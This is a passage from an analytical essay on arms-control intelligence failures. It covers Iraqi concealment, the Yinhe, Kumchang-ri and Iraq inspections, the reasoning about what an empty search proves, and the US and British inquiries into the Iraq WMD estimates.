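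The quantity also does not match the estimate. If each of the 5,000 munitions had still held 10 kilograms of agent, the total would have been 50 tonnes, half the estimate's lowest figure. No one has shown that Iraq was keeping them as a usable reserve. A state can lose track of weapons, especially after two wars, and lost weapons leave the same gap in the records as hidden ones.

### Why Iraq behaved as if it had weapons

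Iraq's behaviour was one of the strongest reasons to suspect it. For years it blocked inspectors, hid documents and changed its account, and scholars and officials disagree about why.

The concealment began while Iraq still had something to hide. In a lecture at Oxford, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023) drew on captured Iraqi records and the private papers of officials and inspectors. She said that in the spring of 1991, Iraq's weapons scientists recommended declaring everything, but Kamil, who was also Saddam's son-in-law, decided to declare only what he thought foreigners already knew.

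Within months, inspectors had photographed trucks carrying undeclared nuclear equipment away from a military base. Iraqi officials feared that also admitting to thousands of undeclared chemical weapons would provoke an attack, so they destroyed the weapons in secret. After his capture, Saddam conceded that doing so without UN supervision had been a mistake.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that past lies had trapped Iraq, because revealing more made it less likely that the UN would lift its sanctions, while continuing to deny everything also kept them in place.

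In 1995, when inspectors had evidence of a biological weapons programme, Saddam's advisers argued about whether to admit to it. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to. Kamil warned that a confession would make the inspectors reopen every other file, because Iraq had disguised its biological work within its chemical declarations. He was particularly worried about a gap of 17 tonnes in the biological accounts, and asked, "How can we know when this file will be closed?" In July Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents but falsely, and implausibly, denied having put them into weapons.

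Kamil defected to Jordan the next month. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraq moved boxes of hidden documents to a chicken farm he owned and hinted to inspectors that they should look there. At the time, this convinced American analysts that Iraq was skilled at deception and told the truth only when caught. The CIA judged in a later review that Iraq had genuinely been trying to come clean while saving face. Jafar, the former head of the nuclear weapons programme, later wrote that "One cover-up led to another, and another" (quoted from a history of the inspections in Milan 2020, *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*).

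Pauly accepts much of this account but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. A threat can make a state comply only if the state believes that complying will end the punishment. Iraq had little reason to believe this, particularly after March 1997, when US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that disarmament should be enough to lift the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that the choice was between "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

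Pauly and Braut-Hegghammer differ mostly in emphasis, since Braut-Hegghammer also treats the uncertain reward as part of the dilemma. But the difference matters for designing an agreement. If Pauly is right, better Iraqi record-keeping would not have been enough, because the United States also needed to make a believable promise.

The best-known explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iran was the main reason he wanted such weapons, and that he believed they had stopped Iranian ground offensives in the 1980s. According to Braut-Hegghammer, UN inspectors suggested as early as 1992 that Iraq was reluctant to look disarmed to its neighbours.

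The evidence that Saddam pretended to have weapons is weaker than the evidence that he wanted them because of Iran. Pauly found no new support for a deliberate bluff in the Iraqi records. In early 2002, Iraqi officials even considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to rebut American and British accusations. Braut-Hegghammer found that they mainly worried about exposing former suppliers and breaking treaties against spreading weapons knowledge. They also wanted to protect details of Iraq's missiles, but military security was not a major theme of the discussion. It probably would have been the main theme if keeping Iran guessing had been central to Saddam's policy.

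The inspections raised concerns about Saddam's own safety, because the organisations that had hidden and destroyed the weapons also protected him. After Kamil's defection, UNSCOM began investigating Iraq's concealment methods and asked for access to military facilities and presidential palaces. An inspector looking for documents there could learn a good deal about where Saddam slept and who guarded him. His suspicion of the inspectors had some basis, as American officials acknowledged in January 1999 that they had collected intelligence on Iraq through UNSCOM.

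On this view, Iraq's obstruction in the late 1990s protected the ruler and his guards, and need not have been a bluff aimed at Iran. This explains the disputes over palaces better than why Iraq lied about VX or biological warheads. Those lies fit the cheater's dilemma more closely, although some also protected the security services, which had tested biological weapons on political prisoners.

Saddam's officials did not always cooperate with inspectors, even when he ordered them to. Some had hidden centrifuge designs and other documents in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Before the war, ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe that the order to cooperate was genuine. Pauly adds that officials feared a new disclosure would anger Saddam, even if he had authorised it.

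Some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said Iraq had no weapons. Generals told the Survey Group they had thought there was a plan to use chemical weapons against an invasion, though they knew nothing about it themselves. A foreign spy who accurately reported such a belief could still have misled his government.

These explanations can all be partly true, because different people obstructed inspectors for different reasons and at different times. Fear of an attack best explains the secret destruction in 1991, while the later fight over the palaces had more to do with Saddam's security. When the inspectors returned in the winter of 2002, Iraqi officials' efforts to avoid suspicion created more of it. They removed some historical information from their new declaration because they feared that Washington would treat it as a violation, and critics then accused them of leaving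 things out. They also told staff never to use the words "nerve gas" in any communication, which looked to outsiders like an attempt to remove evidence, although Iraq had no nerve gas.

In early 2003, Amir al-Saadi, the official who presented Iraq's case to the world, proposed ways to settle the remaining questions about the weapons destroyed in 1991. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Hans Blix thought the proposals could have worked within months, though nobody could have reconstructed every figure. The invasion began before anyone could find out whether the proposals would work.

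## On-site inspection: the Yinhe, Kumchang-ri and Iraq before the war

One way to settle an accusation of hidden weapons is to send people to look. This worked in 1993, when the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for poison gas, and again in 1999, when it suspected North Korea of building a nuclear plant inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. In Iraq, inspectors made hundreds of visits and found no banned stockpile, but the invasion went ahead.

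### The Yinhe, 1993

The Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, left the port of Dalian on 15 July 1993. American officials said its cargo for Iran included thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, used to make nerve gas. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), US intelligence had learned earlier that summer that Iran had placed a large order with China for such ingredients. John Tkacik, then the chief China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, recalls in van Heijst's *Spy vs Spy* (2018), "We thought this was solid gold intelligence".

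The accusation was unusually precise. Officials suspected about two dozen of the ship's 782 containers, according to a New York Times report reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Yinhe Incident* (2008). Tkacik recalls one container that customs officers in Singapore found on the ship's manifest but could not open because the containers were packed too tightly. He says American attachés then watched the ship throughout a 12-hour stop in Jakarta. He was speaking eight years later, and his dates don't all fit the ship's voyage.

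The United States had no legal authority to board the ship on the high seas, so American warships and aircraft followed it while diplomats argued. Several Gulf states refused to let it dock. China says it proposed an inspection by a third party on 4 August and that the Americans at first refused. The Yinhe drifted for more than 20 days, and its crew ran short of fresh water.

The two governments finally agreed that the ship would dock at Dammam, Saudi Arabia, and that Saudi officials would direct the search. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) notes that American officials avoided calling this a "deal" because China regarded its shipping as its own affair. Saudi control allowed China to accept a search without submitting to an American one.

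Tkacik says the team went straight to the suspect container and found "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff". The inspectors then opened the other containers. On 4 September representatives of all three governments certified that the chemicals were not on board, and the United States promised to inform the ship's remaining ports of call.

The United States did not apologise, though a State Department spokesman called the inconvenience "unfortunate". According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*, China demanded a public apology and $13 million, and argued that American intelligence could be just as wrong about Chinese missile parts going to Pakistan. The United States had imposed sanctions over those parts only weeks earlier. The false alarm gave China an easy reply to that accusation, which was much better founded and probably true.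 In 1997 Robert Einhorn of the State Department told a U.S. Senate hearing that he was still confident of it.

Some officials did not accept that they had been wrong about the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reported that several insisted the crew had secretly unloaded or dumped the chemicals. Others suspected a Chinese "sting" because China had publicised the dispute first and offered an inspection early, though an innocent government would probably have done both too.

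By 1997 Einhorn had a more plausible explanation. He told the senators that the Americans had learned that somebody intended to load the chemicals, "and so we assumed that they were" on board. Di Hua, a researcher at Stanford, had suggested in 1994 that the chemicals were on an early manifest and that Chinese customs had stopped them. If so, the intelligence about the order was right, but the Americans were wrong to assume that the chemicals had been loaded.

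### Kumchang-ri, 1998 to 2000

In August 1998, American newspapers reported that intelligence analysts believed about 15,000 North Koreans were working on a secret underground nuclear site. The Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* described the site as a suspected reactor or reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Either would have broken the 1994 Agreed Framework, in which North Korea promised to freeze its nuclear programme in return for fuel oil and safer reactors.

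The suspicion began with 1989 satellite pictures of tunnels and pipelines near the North Korean village of Kumchang-ri. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, analysts became more worried when they found that the military crew that had built North Korea's main nuclear complex was working there too. The workers had removed enough earth to make room for a reactor, and the dams and pipes looked like part of a cooling system. FAS's *Kumchangni* adds South Korean reports of a 3,000-volt fence and a large guard force. One opposition politician in Seoul claimed the site would eventually produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

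All of this was fairly likely if the site was a hidden reactor, but also if it was some other military project, since North Korea puts so much underground. Quinones, a former State Department North Korea desk officer who had visited the country often, made this point in 1998 in *North Korea's Underground Construction*. He thought intelligence officials had leaked the claim to influence policy, and urged the United States to demand an inspection before drawing conclusions.

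The Agreed Framework gave the United States no right to visit such a site without North Korea's consent. North Korea asked for $300 million to allow a visit. After four rounds of talks, the two sides agreed on 16 March 1999 that an American team could visit in May and that more visits could follow. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* records that, in return, the United States promised "a step to improve political and economic relations".

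That step was a farming project, with 100,000 tonnes of American food for labourers and a supply of seed potatoes. The Secretary of State denied that it was payment for access, but GAO's *U.S. Bilateral Food Assistance to North Korea Had Mixed Results* (2000) reported that, according to American officials, the North Koreans saw it partly as payment. Other accounts put the food provided for access at 500,000 or 600,000 tonnes. NTI values the larger amount at about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first demanded.

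Total American food aid to North Korea rose from 200,000 tonnes in the 1998 fiscal year to 695,194 in 1999, then fell to 265,000 in 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service. The country was suffering a famine and the UN was appealing for food, so some of the increase would probably have come anyway. The official denial is still hard to believe in full. Giving a state food in exchange for access to an empty tunnel also risks encouraging it to dig another.

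The 14-member team spent three days at the site in May 1999, mostly underground. Rubin (1999) reported in *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* that the team measured and filmed all the underground areas and crossed them several times on routes it chose. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there. Technical experts concluded that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for reprocessing, though North Korea could convert them with substantial work.

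North Korea's news agency responded to the result in June 1999 by saying that the country's openness had put the United States "in an embarrassing position". A second team visited in May 2000 and found the site unchanged (Reeker 2000, *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility*). The Agreed Framework survived, which had been the Clinton administration's main goal for the visits.

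Nobody outside North Korea has established what the tunnels were for. A defector later claimed that they vented fumes from a uranium mill about 30 km away, which seems an odd use for so large a complex. *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* (Albright and Faragasso, 2026) also uses the name Kumchang-ri for an outdoor site where North Korea reportedly tests explosives for nuclear weapons. Even if that site is nearby, it is not the underground reactor that analysts had feared.

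The visits covered only one mountain, so they could not clear the whole country. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium, which it had begun some time after 1995. The analysts had been right to suspect North Korea of cheating, but wrong about the place and the method.

### Iraq, November 2002 to March 2003

The accusation against Iraq covered an entire country and was based on the purchases, informants and satellite pictures described in earlier sections. The Security Council had authorized the inspectors to go anywhere without warning.

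By late February 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, 44 of them new, according to its report, as published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The inspectors gave no notice of any visit and nearly always got in promptly. They saw no convincing evidence that the Iraqis had known in advance where the teams were going.

The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives final totals of 731 inspections at 411 sites for UNMOVIC and 237 inspections at 148 sites for the IAEA. The combined total of 968 inspections is well above the Congressional Research Service's count of 750, although the two sources give similar numbers of sites.

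Foreign intelligence agencies gave the inspectors leads, but none uncovered a stockpile or an active weapons programme. The two best-known nuclear leads failed within months, when the IAEA concluded that the aluminium tubes were for a rocket and that the Niger papers were forged. The inspectors were able to detect violations, since they established that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the UN's range limit. Iraq began destroying those missiles in March.

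The inspectors' reports to the Security Council were less clear than this record might suggest. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British inquiry led by John Chilcot, Hans Blix found "relatively little tangible progress to note" in his written report at the end of February. He was more positive on 7 March, when he told the Council that his teams had met "relatively few difficulties" over access and asked for months to finish the work (Blix, 2003, *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*). UNMOVIC's last report on the inspections, written after the invasion, said the inspections had not shortened the list of unresolved issues.

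Mohamed ElBaradei was much firmer, telling the Council on 7 March that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The two men differed partly because they had to answer different questions. By then, the main question for ElBaradei's agency was whether Iraq had restarted its nuclear work (IAEA, 2003). Inspectors can make good progress on that by visiting the places where such work would have to happen.

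Blix also had to establish what had happened to weapons and ingredients from before 1991. UNMOVIC said this would take documents, physical evidence or testimony from people involved. Finding a warehouse empty provided none of these, so his inspectors could search hundreds of sites without resolving any of the open questions.

Blix (2003) reports in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that UN staff left in good order and with Iraq's full cooperation when the UN withdrew them in March. After the inspections, most members of the Council remained unconvinced that force was necessary, while the United States still believed it was.

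### What an empty search proves

A search that finds nothing does not prove a state innocent, because a guilty state will try to hide its weapons. In January 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, went further. He suggested that the inspectors' failure to find new evidence could itself be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating, a claim that is sometimes called absurd.

How much the search proves depends on how often it would miss something real. Suppose an accuser thinks there is a 50% chance that a ship carries banned chemicals, and a full search would have a 90% chance of finding them if they were aboard. If the search finds nothing, the accuser's estimate should fall to about 9%. If the inspectors can open only a tenth of the containers, chosen at random, and any chemicals would be in a single container, finding nothing should lower the estimate only to about 47%.

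Finding nothing should not raise suspicion in either case. An honest search of a ship with no chemicals aboard will always find nothing, while a search of a ship carrying them will find nothing only if the crew has hidden them well. An empty search is therefore at least as likely if the accused is innocent as if they are guilty. If the crew could have hidden the chemicals well, suspicion should fall only slightly.

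Other evidence found during a search can raise suspicion. A freshly scrubbed floor and missing records at a supposed warehouse, for example, may be more likely if the site was used for weapons. Iraqi obstruction in the 1990s was evidence of this kind, though some of it came from fear for Saddam's safety.

A strong suspicion can reasonably survive a long search that finds nothing. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure in November 2002 that Iraq had chemical stockpiles, and gave such stockpiles a 50% chance of escaping 16 weeks of inspections. The analyst should still have been about 82% sure in March. With a 20% chance of escape, the figure would be 64%. These numbers are only illustrations, but the American agencies' confidence should have fallen whatever numbers they chose. Each failed lead should also have made them trust its source less, including about sites nobody had yet visited.

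If a search finds nothing, an accuser who still claims that something was hidden needs evidence of concealment that does not depend on the original accusation. There was plenty of such evidence in 1991, when inspectors photographed Iraqi trucks leaving a base with undeclared nuclear equipment, but much less in 2003.

The value of an inspection also depends partly on what the accused could have moved beforehand. Sceptics worried that North Korea had taken equipment out of Kumchang-ri during the nine months between the first news reports and the visit. It could have removed machines, but it could hardly have changed the shape of the caverns, and unfinished rock is difficult to fake. Similar reasoning weakens the theory that the Yinhe's crew had dumped the chemicals. If Tkacik's memory is right, the suspect container was wedged in the hold and was full of toys at Dammam.

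### Why two accusations ended and the third did not

| | Yinhe | Kumchang-ri | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors had to check | One ship | One tunnel complex | A whole country and its past |
| Wait for access after the public accusation | About three weeks | Nine months | About two months after the October estimate, though suspicion was much older |
| Who searched | Saudi officials, with Chinese and American participants | An American team | UN inspectors |
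| American commitment | To a joint inspection | To better relations if the visit removed suspicion | None to accept an empty result |

Inspections were more conclusive when there was a specific place to check. Once inspectors had opened every container on the Yinhe, there were no others to search, whereas in Iraq someone could always ask them to look somewhere else. James Acton, the physicist who reprinted the New York Times report, used the Yinhe and Kumchang-ri as examples of how poorly inspections uncover secret activity when the intelligence guiding them is bad. He is right about catching cheats, but an innocent party is better off facing a specific false accusation than a vague one, because a visit can refute it.

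The longest wait for access was at Kumchang-ri, where it did little harm because a reactor hall is hard to disguise. The same delay would ruin a search for something portable, such as a vial of bacteria or a rack of AI chips. In Iraq, the larger problem was the lack of time at the end. Blix wanted months more for inspections, but the United States already had an army waiting in the Gulf.

Commitments made before a search also help, because they make it harder for the accuser to change afterwards what the search was meant to settle. At Dammam an American adviser took part in the inspection, and the United States then signed the result. At Kumchang-ri the American team chose its own methods, so officials in Washington could not easily complain that the search had been too weak. Iraq had no comparable promise that a clean result would end the matter. Pauly argues that Iraq had doubted for years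 that disarming would bring any reward.

The accuser must also want an answer, or at least be willing to accept one. The Clinton administration had reason to hope the tunnel was empty, because a reactor would have wrecked its agreement with North Korea. The Yinhe fits this condition less well. One senior official told the Los Angeles Times, "I don't give a good goddamn whether it was on the ship or not", because he cared about showing that the United States would act. His government still signed the certificate. Letting a cargo ship sail on was embarrassing, but it was much easier than calling off an invasion.

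The nuclear part of the Iraq case suggests that this willingness mattered more than having a specific place to check. The claims about tubes and uranium were specific, and ElBaradei had answered both by 7 March. But on 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong. By then a better inspection would probably not have changed his mind, although a better one earlier might have persuaded others in Washington and London.

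### An accusation nobody can yet check

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also accused China of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). China denied the allegations (Michigan Public, 2026).

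The United States later released some of its evidence. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, reports that a remote station in Kazakhstan detected a tiny earthquake that day. DiNanno said China hid its tests by "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. A muffled explosion would produce a weak signal, but so would a small natural earthquake or a conventional blast.

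Decoupling is a real technique and the claim may well be true, but the weakness of the signal is not evidence for it. Evidence of a suitable cavity at Lop Nur, China's test site, would support the claim, as would features of the signal that earthquakes rarely produce. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, examines pictures of the site to assess the allegation. Eleven days after DiNanno's speech, no other government had confirmed the allegation, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM.

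The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would allow international inspectors to visit a suspected test site, but it has never come into force, so the United States has no agreed right to send inspectors to Lop Nur. An underground nuclear explosion leaves radioactive material in the rock for decades, and inspectors who knew where to drill might still find it. China could invite inspectors, as North Korea eventually did. Without an inspection, China has no easy way to disprove the accusation if it is false and can keep denying it if it is true.

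## Why the analysts were wrong: official inquiries and tests of judgement

By 2004 it was clear that the agencies had been wrong about Iraq, and politicians in Washington and London wanted to know why. The Senate's intelligence committee reported in 2004 and 2008, and the WMD Commission in 2005. In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004, and John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry followed in 2016. The inquiries agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over politics, partly because none of the American ones had authority to examine the whole path from raw intelligence to the decision for war.

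### What each inquiry could examine

| Inquiry | Task | Evidence | Main finding | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 2004 | Quality of American intelligence on Iraq | More than 200 interviews and 30,000 pages | Most key judgements overstated the evidence or lacked support | How officials used the intelligence |
| Butler, 2004 | Accuracy of British intelligence on banned weapons | British intelligence reports and joint assessments | Over-reliance on doubtful sources, but no deliberate distortion | The decision to go to war |
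| WMD Commission, 2005 | Why the American agencies were wrong | All the agencies' documents on Iraq's weapons | Analysts were "dead wrong" but believed what they wrote | How officials used the intelligence |
| Senate, 2008 | Whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence | Five major speeches and hundreds of intelligence papers | Officials often sounded surer than the agencies, and some claims had no support | Why officials made unsupported claims |
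| Chilcot, 2016 | Britain's part in the war, 2001 to 2009 | Government papers, joint assessments and witnesses | Ministers presented the threat with unjustified certainty | Whether the war was legal |

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote its 511-page report without seeing some of the most misleading intelligence, because the White House refused its request for the President's Daily Briefs on Iraq's weapons. The WMD Commission did see the briefs, and its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the daily reports to senior officials "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the October 2002 estimate. Their headlines and constant repetition suggested many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

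The commission also interviewed policymakers, but only to learn how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgements. It had no authority to investigate how politicians then used those judgements.

The Senate committee took up that question in 2008. Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that the committee found many general claims, such as that Iraq had banned weapons, matched the faulty intelligence, but several specific claims did not. The intelligence did not support Donald Rumsfeld's statement that Iraq had weapons plants too deep underground for conventional bombs. It contradicted the suggestion that Saddam Hussein was ready to give banned weapons to terrorists for attacks on the United States.

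The committee approved the report by 10 votes to 5. Some Republicans objected that it had given the officials no chance to respond and had ignored similar statements by the Clinton administration. In *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, a speech to the Senate, the committee's Democratic chairman, Rockefeller (2008), accused the administration of manipulating what it declassified. But he acknowledged that where a statement lacked support, the committee "renders no judgment as to why". The report is therefore good evidence of misrepresentation, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone was lying.

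### Assumptions that nobody tested

The simplest explanation is that analysts began with a sensible suspicion and stopped checking it. The Senate committee called this "group think", a psychologist's term for members of a group conforming to what they believe is its consensus.

The assumption affected what the agencies collected as well as how they read it. Intelligence officers had instructions to find Iraq's weapons and measure its production, but none to find out whether the weapons existed. Analysts tended to value a source who described the programmes and to assume that one who denied them was lying or didn't know, so human sources could increase their suspicion but not reduce it.

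The CIA's nuclear analysts told the WMD Commission that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States had no human source inside Iraq reporting on its weapons after 1998, so its intelligence agencies had no means of getting the evidence that would have changed the analysts' minds.

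Writing the estimate gave the agencies a chance to look at the evidence again, but they finished it in under three weeks. The officers in charge had their instructions by 12 September 2002 and started by borrowing language from older papers. They circulated a draft on the 23rd, met the agencies' analysts for one day on the 25th, and had the finished text approved and printed on 1 October. They did not send it to outside experts. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces such estimates, told the Senate committee that outsiders would have been "an amen chorus". Outsiders may well have agreed with the estimate, but they could still have asked how many people had actually seen a mobile laboratory.

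Long after the estimate's judgements had begun to prove wrong, one of its main drafters told the commission he would still give it an "A".

Each judgement also supported the next, as with the trucks at the ammunition depots. Both American inquiries called this "layering" and criticised the agencies for not carrying the doubts about one judgement into the next. Chemical weapons analysts had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had little of a chemical programme, one of them told the commission, before Curveball's account of germ factories made them more confident that it had one.

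The British did no better. The Iraq Inquiry found that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's agreed assessments, nor the policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had banned weapons or programmes. Saddam had in fact secretly destroyed the weapons, but on 18 March 2003 Tony Blair, the prime minister, told Parliament that this idea was "palpably absurd".

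### Overcorrection and poor collection

Suspicion became so hard to shift partly because analysts had been punished twice for missing a threat and never for raising a false alarm. The agencies had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and then the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Butler's committee found the same habit in Britain. It thought that British assessments of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons used a different burden of proof in testing Iraq's declarations, paid too little attention to alternative explanations, and leaned towards the worst case. It also saw signs of over-reaction to earlier mistakes.

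American analysts also had a more respectable reason to assume the worst. They expected that soldiers would soon be facing whatever weapons Iraq had, and an officer issuing gas masks should plan for gas even if it is unlikely. In her article for the Arms Control Association, Ellen Laipson adds that intelligence agencies exist largely to prevent another Pearl Harbor, so analysts see warning as their core job. Their fault was not telling readers that they were assuming the worst. The CIA labelled its paper on Iraq's possible links with al-Qaeda as deliberately speculative, but the October estimate had no such label, so readers could mistake a worst case for the analysts' best guess.

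Poor collection is the easiest explanation for agencies to accept, because it leads to a larger budget. Intelligence on Iraq was indeed scarce, because the United States had relied on UN inspectors from 1991 to 1998 and had prepared few sources of its own for when they left. When the Senate committee asked why the CIA had not put an officer into Iraq, one official said that it was "very hard to sustain". The committee thought the problem was a risk-averse culture, and found no evidence that a lack of money had been a significant obstacle.

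But collecting more intelligence would have helped only if analysts had been willing to learn from it. When the agencies took more satellite pictures, they saw more trucks and became more alarmed. After inspectors returned in November 2002, they found no germ work at a Baghdad vaccine institute named in the estimate, but many analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience. Analysts might have dismissed an honest spy in Baghdad who reported that there were no weapons in the same way.

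### Was it a reasonable mistake?

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University who had reviewed the failure for the CIA, thought the inquiries were too quick to assume that a bad result must come from bad reasoning. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that it was reasonable to infer that Saddam still had weapons of mass destruction. Saddam had owned such weapons, used them, lied about them and obstructed inspectors even though this did enormous harm to his country. Given what analysts knew, it was more plausible that he had kept them than that he had secretly disarmed. Jervis thought better analysis would have reached the same conclusion, but with much less certainty.

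The WMD Commission came close to agreeing. It wrote that if the agencies had openly based their estimate on Iraq's past conduct, it would still have been wrong but "far more defensible". Instead, they backed the inference with secret reporting that was nearly worthless.

This argument is uncomfortable for reformers because it implies that no checklist would have led analysts to the truth. In October 2004, after the Iraq Survey Group had reported, the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, still found it hard to believe that any regime could have behaved so self-destructively.

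Jervis is convincing about the starting point, but less so if readers take him to mean that the error hardly mattered, because the certainty was a large part of the error. An adviser who says that Iraq probably has some old gas shells, on mostly ten-year-old evidence, gives a president a reason to let inspectors carry on, while one who has "high confidence" in an active and growing arsenal gives him a reason to stop waiting. The inference also became less reasonable with each month of inspections. According to people Crail cites who are familiar with the 2008 Senate report, apparently neither the agencies nor the administration tried to reassess the October findings after the inspectors went back.

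### How much was politics?

The WMD Commission asked the analysts whether political pressure had changed any of their judgements, and they all said no. The CIA's ombudsman had also investigated and found no such case. He did think the Iraq analysts had worked under more pressure than any others in the agency's history, in the sense that they had to produce so much, for so long, for such senior people.

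Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already taken. Analysts knew which answers would be welcome. He thought this swayed them without their noticing, so asking them whether anyone had pressured them was the wrong question and would reveal little.

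The commission had heard something similar from the holder of Pillar's post, whom it did not name. He described a "zeitgeist" of official interest in Iraq's weapons and a growing conviction that war was coming. He also said he didn't see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion from the intelligence they had. Laipson also thought the commission should have looked beyond whether anyone had altered a sentence.

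Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, offered a more specific theory in *Fixing the Facts* (2011). Leaders who have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy have a strong motive to press intelligence agencies to agree, directly or by hints, because the public regards intelligence as neutral. Rovner argues that this is why cautious estimates hardened in 2002, when the Bush administration was making its case for war, and why nobody softened them once the inspectors were back.

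The best evidence of undue influence on the estimates is their timing. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) points out that the agencies had the same managers and methods from 1998 to 2001 as in 2002, but their earlier estimates were more cautious and more accurate. Poor methods alone do not easily explain why the estimates were so much worse in 2002. An earlier study, excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), concluded only that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

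However, the agencies also had new evidence by 2002, and almost all of it was bad. Curveball's reports began in 2000, the tubes appeared in 2001 and the truck sightings came in the spring of 2002. The agencies had firmed up their judgement on biological weapons by October 2001, well before the public campaign for war. The commission noted that most of the fundamental errors had reached policymakers long before the estimate.

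The White House asked for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002, four months before senators asked for the estimate, when there was no classified estimate to base it on. Prados uses documents of this kind in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* to support the charge of politicisation. The unclassified paper and the estimate were then written in parallel, and the unclassified paper lost its caveats when officials tried to make the two consistent. The commission blamed a clumsy process, though the edit also suited the White House, which had ordered the paper.

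The clearest case of pressure to conform came after the invasion. One CIA analyst concluded in late 2003 that Curveball was a fabricator. His office director accused him of "making waves", and he had to leave the CIA's weapons centre, as did a colleague who had pressed for a reassessment of Iraq's chemical weapons. Managers worried about how a reversal would look to the agency's leaders and to policymakers. The commission called this bad management and the Carnegie Endowment called it politics, but either way analysts had an incentive not to correct the record.

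Even so, the commission had reason to think the problem went beyond Iraq. In an April 2004 survey, 17% of the weapons centre's analysts said some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views. The figure was 23% across the CIA's whole analytical directorate.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something that the others don't, so the record can at least narrow them down.

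| If this was the main cause | One would expect | The record |
|---|---|---|
| Untested assumptions | Analysts to dismiss good evidence against the weapons | They did, repeatedly |
| Overcorrection after 1991 | The same agencies to exaggerate other states' programmes | Mixed: in Libya they were largely right about nuclear and chemical weapons, but apparently wrong about a biological programme |
| Poor collection | People with better access to be less certain | UN inspectors inside Iraq were less certain |
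| Political pressure | Judgements to bend most where leaders pushed hardest | The CIA resisted claims of an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda |

Iraq's alleged ties to al-Qaeda are the most useful comparison, because on that subject officials pressed analysts towards a conclusion they did not already believe. According to Rockefeller, Pentagon officials tried to shape the CIA's work on it in late 2002 and, when that failed, produced an alternative analysis. If pressure alone could produce a false judgement, it should have done so here. Pressure seems to have had more effect on the weapons judgements, where analysts already believed most of what their leaders wanted to hear.

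The commission treated Libya as a success for the agencies, which had correctly judged that it had nuclear and chemical programmes. But agencies that suspect every country will be right about the guilty ones, so these two judgements are less informative about false positives than the agencies' doubtful judgement about a biological programme, which the Arms Control Association reported.

Jervis stressed that intelligence services in countries opposed to the war, such as France and Germany, also believed that Iraq had some banned weapons. These services had no need to please the White House. Their agreement is strong evidence that politics did not create the belief, though weaker than it appears because the services were sharing the same few sources. It also does little to show whether politics made the analysts so certain.

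Dissent inside the American system was narrower than people often remember. Apart from the dispute over the tubes, the main objection came from the Air Force. The other agencies thought Iraq's small unmanned aircraft were probably meant to spread biological agents. The Air Force judged, correctly, that this was possible but other missions were more likely. It knew aircraft best, just as the Energy Department knew centrifuges best, and that was a good reason to give its footnote extra weight.

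Nobody in these disputes suggested that Iraq had no banned weapons. Robin Cook, who resigned from the British cabinet over the war on 17 March 2003, had reached a different view from much the same information. He thought Iraq probably had no weapon it could deliver against a city, but he still assumed it probably had biological toxins and battlefield chemical shells.

### Testing the methods

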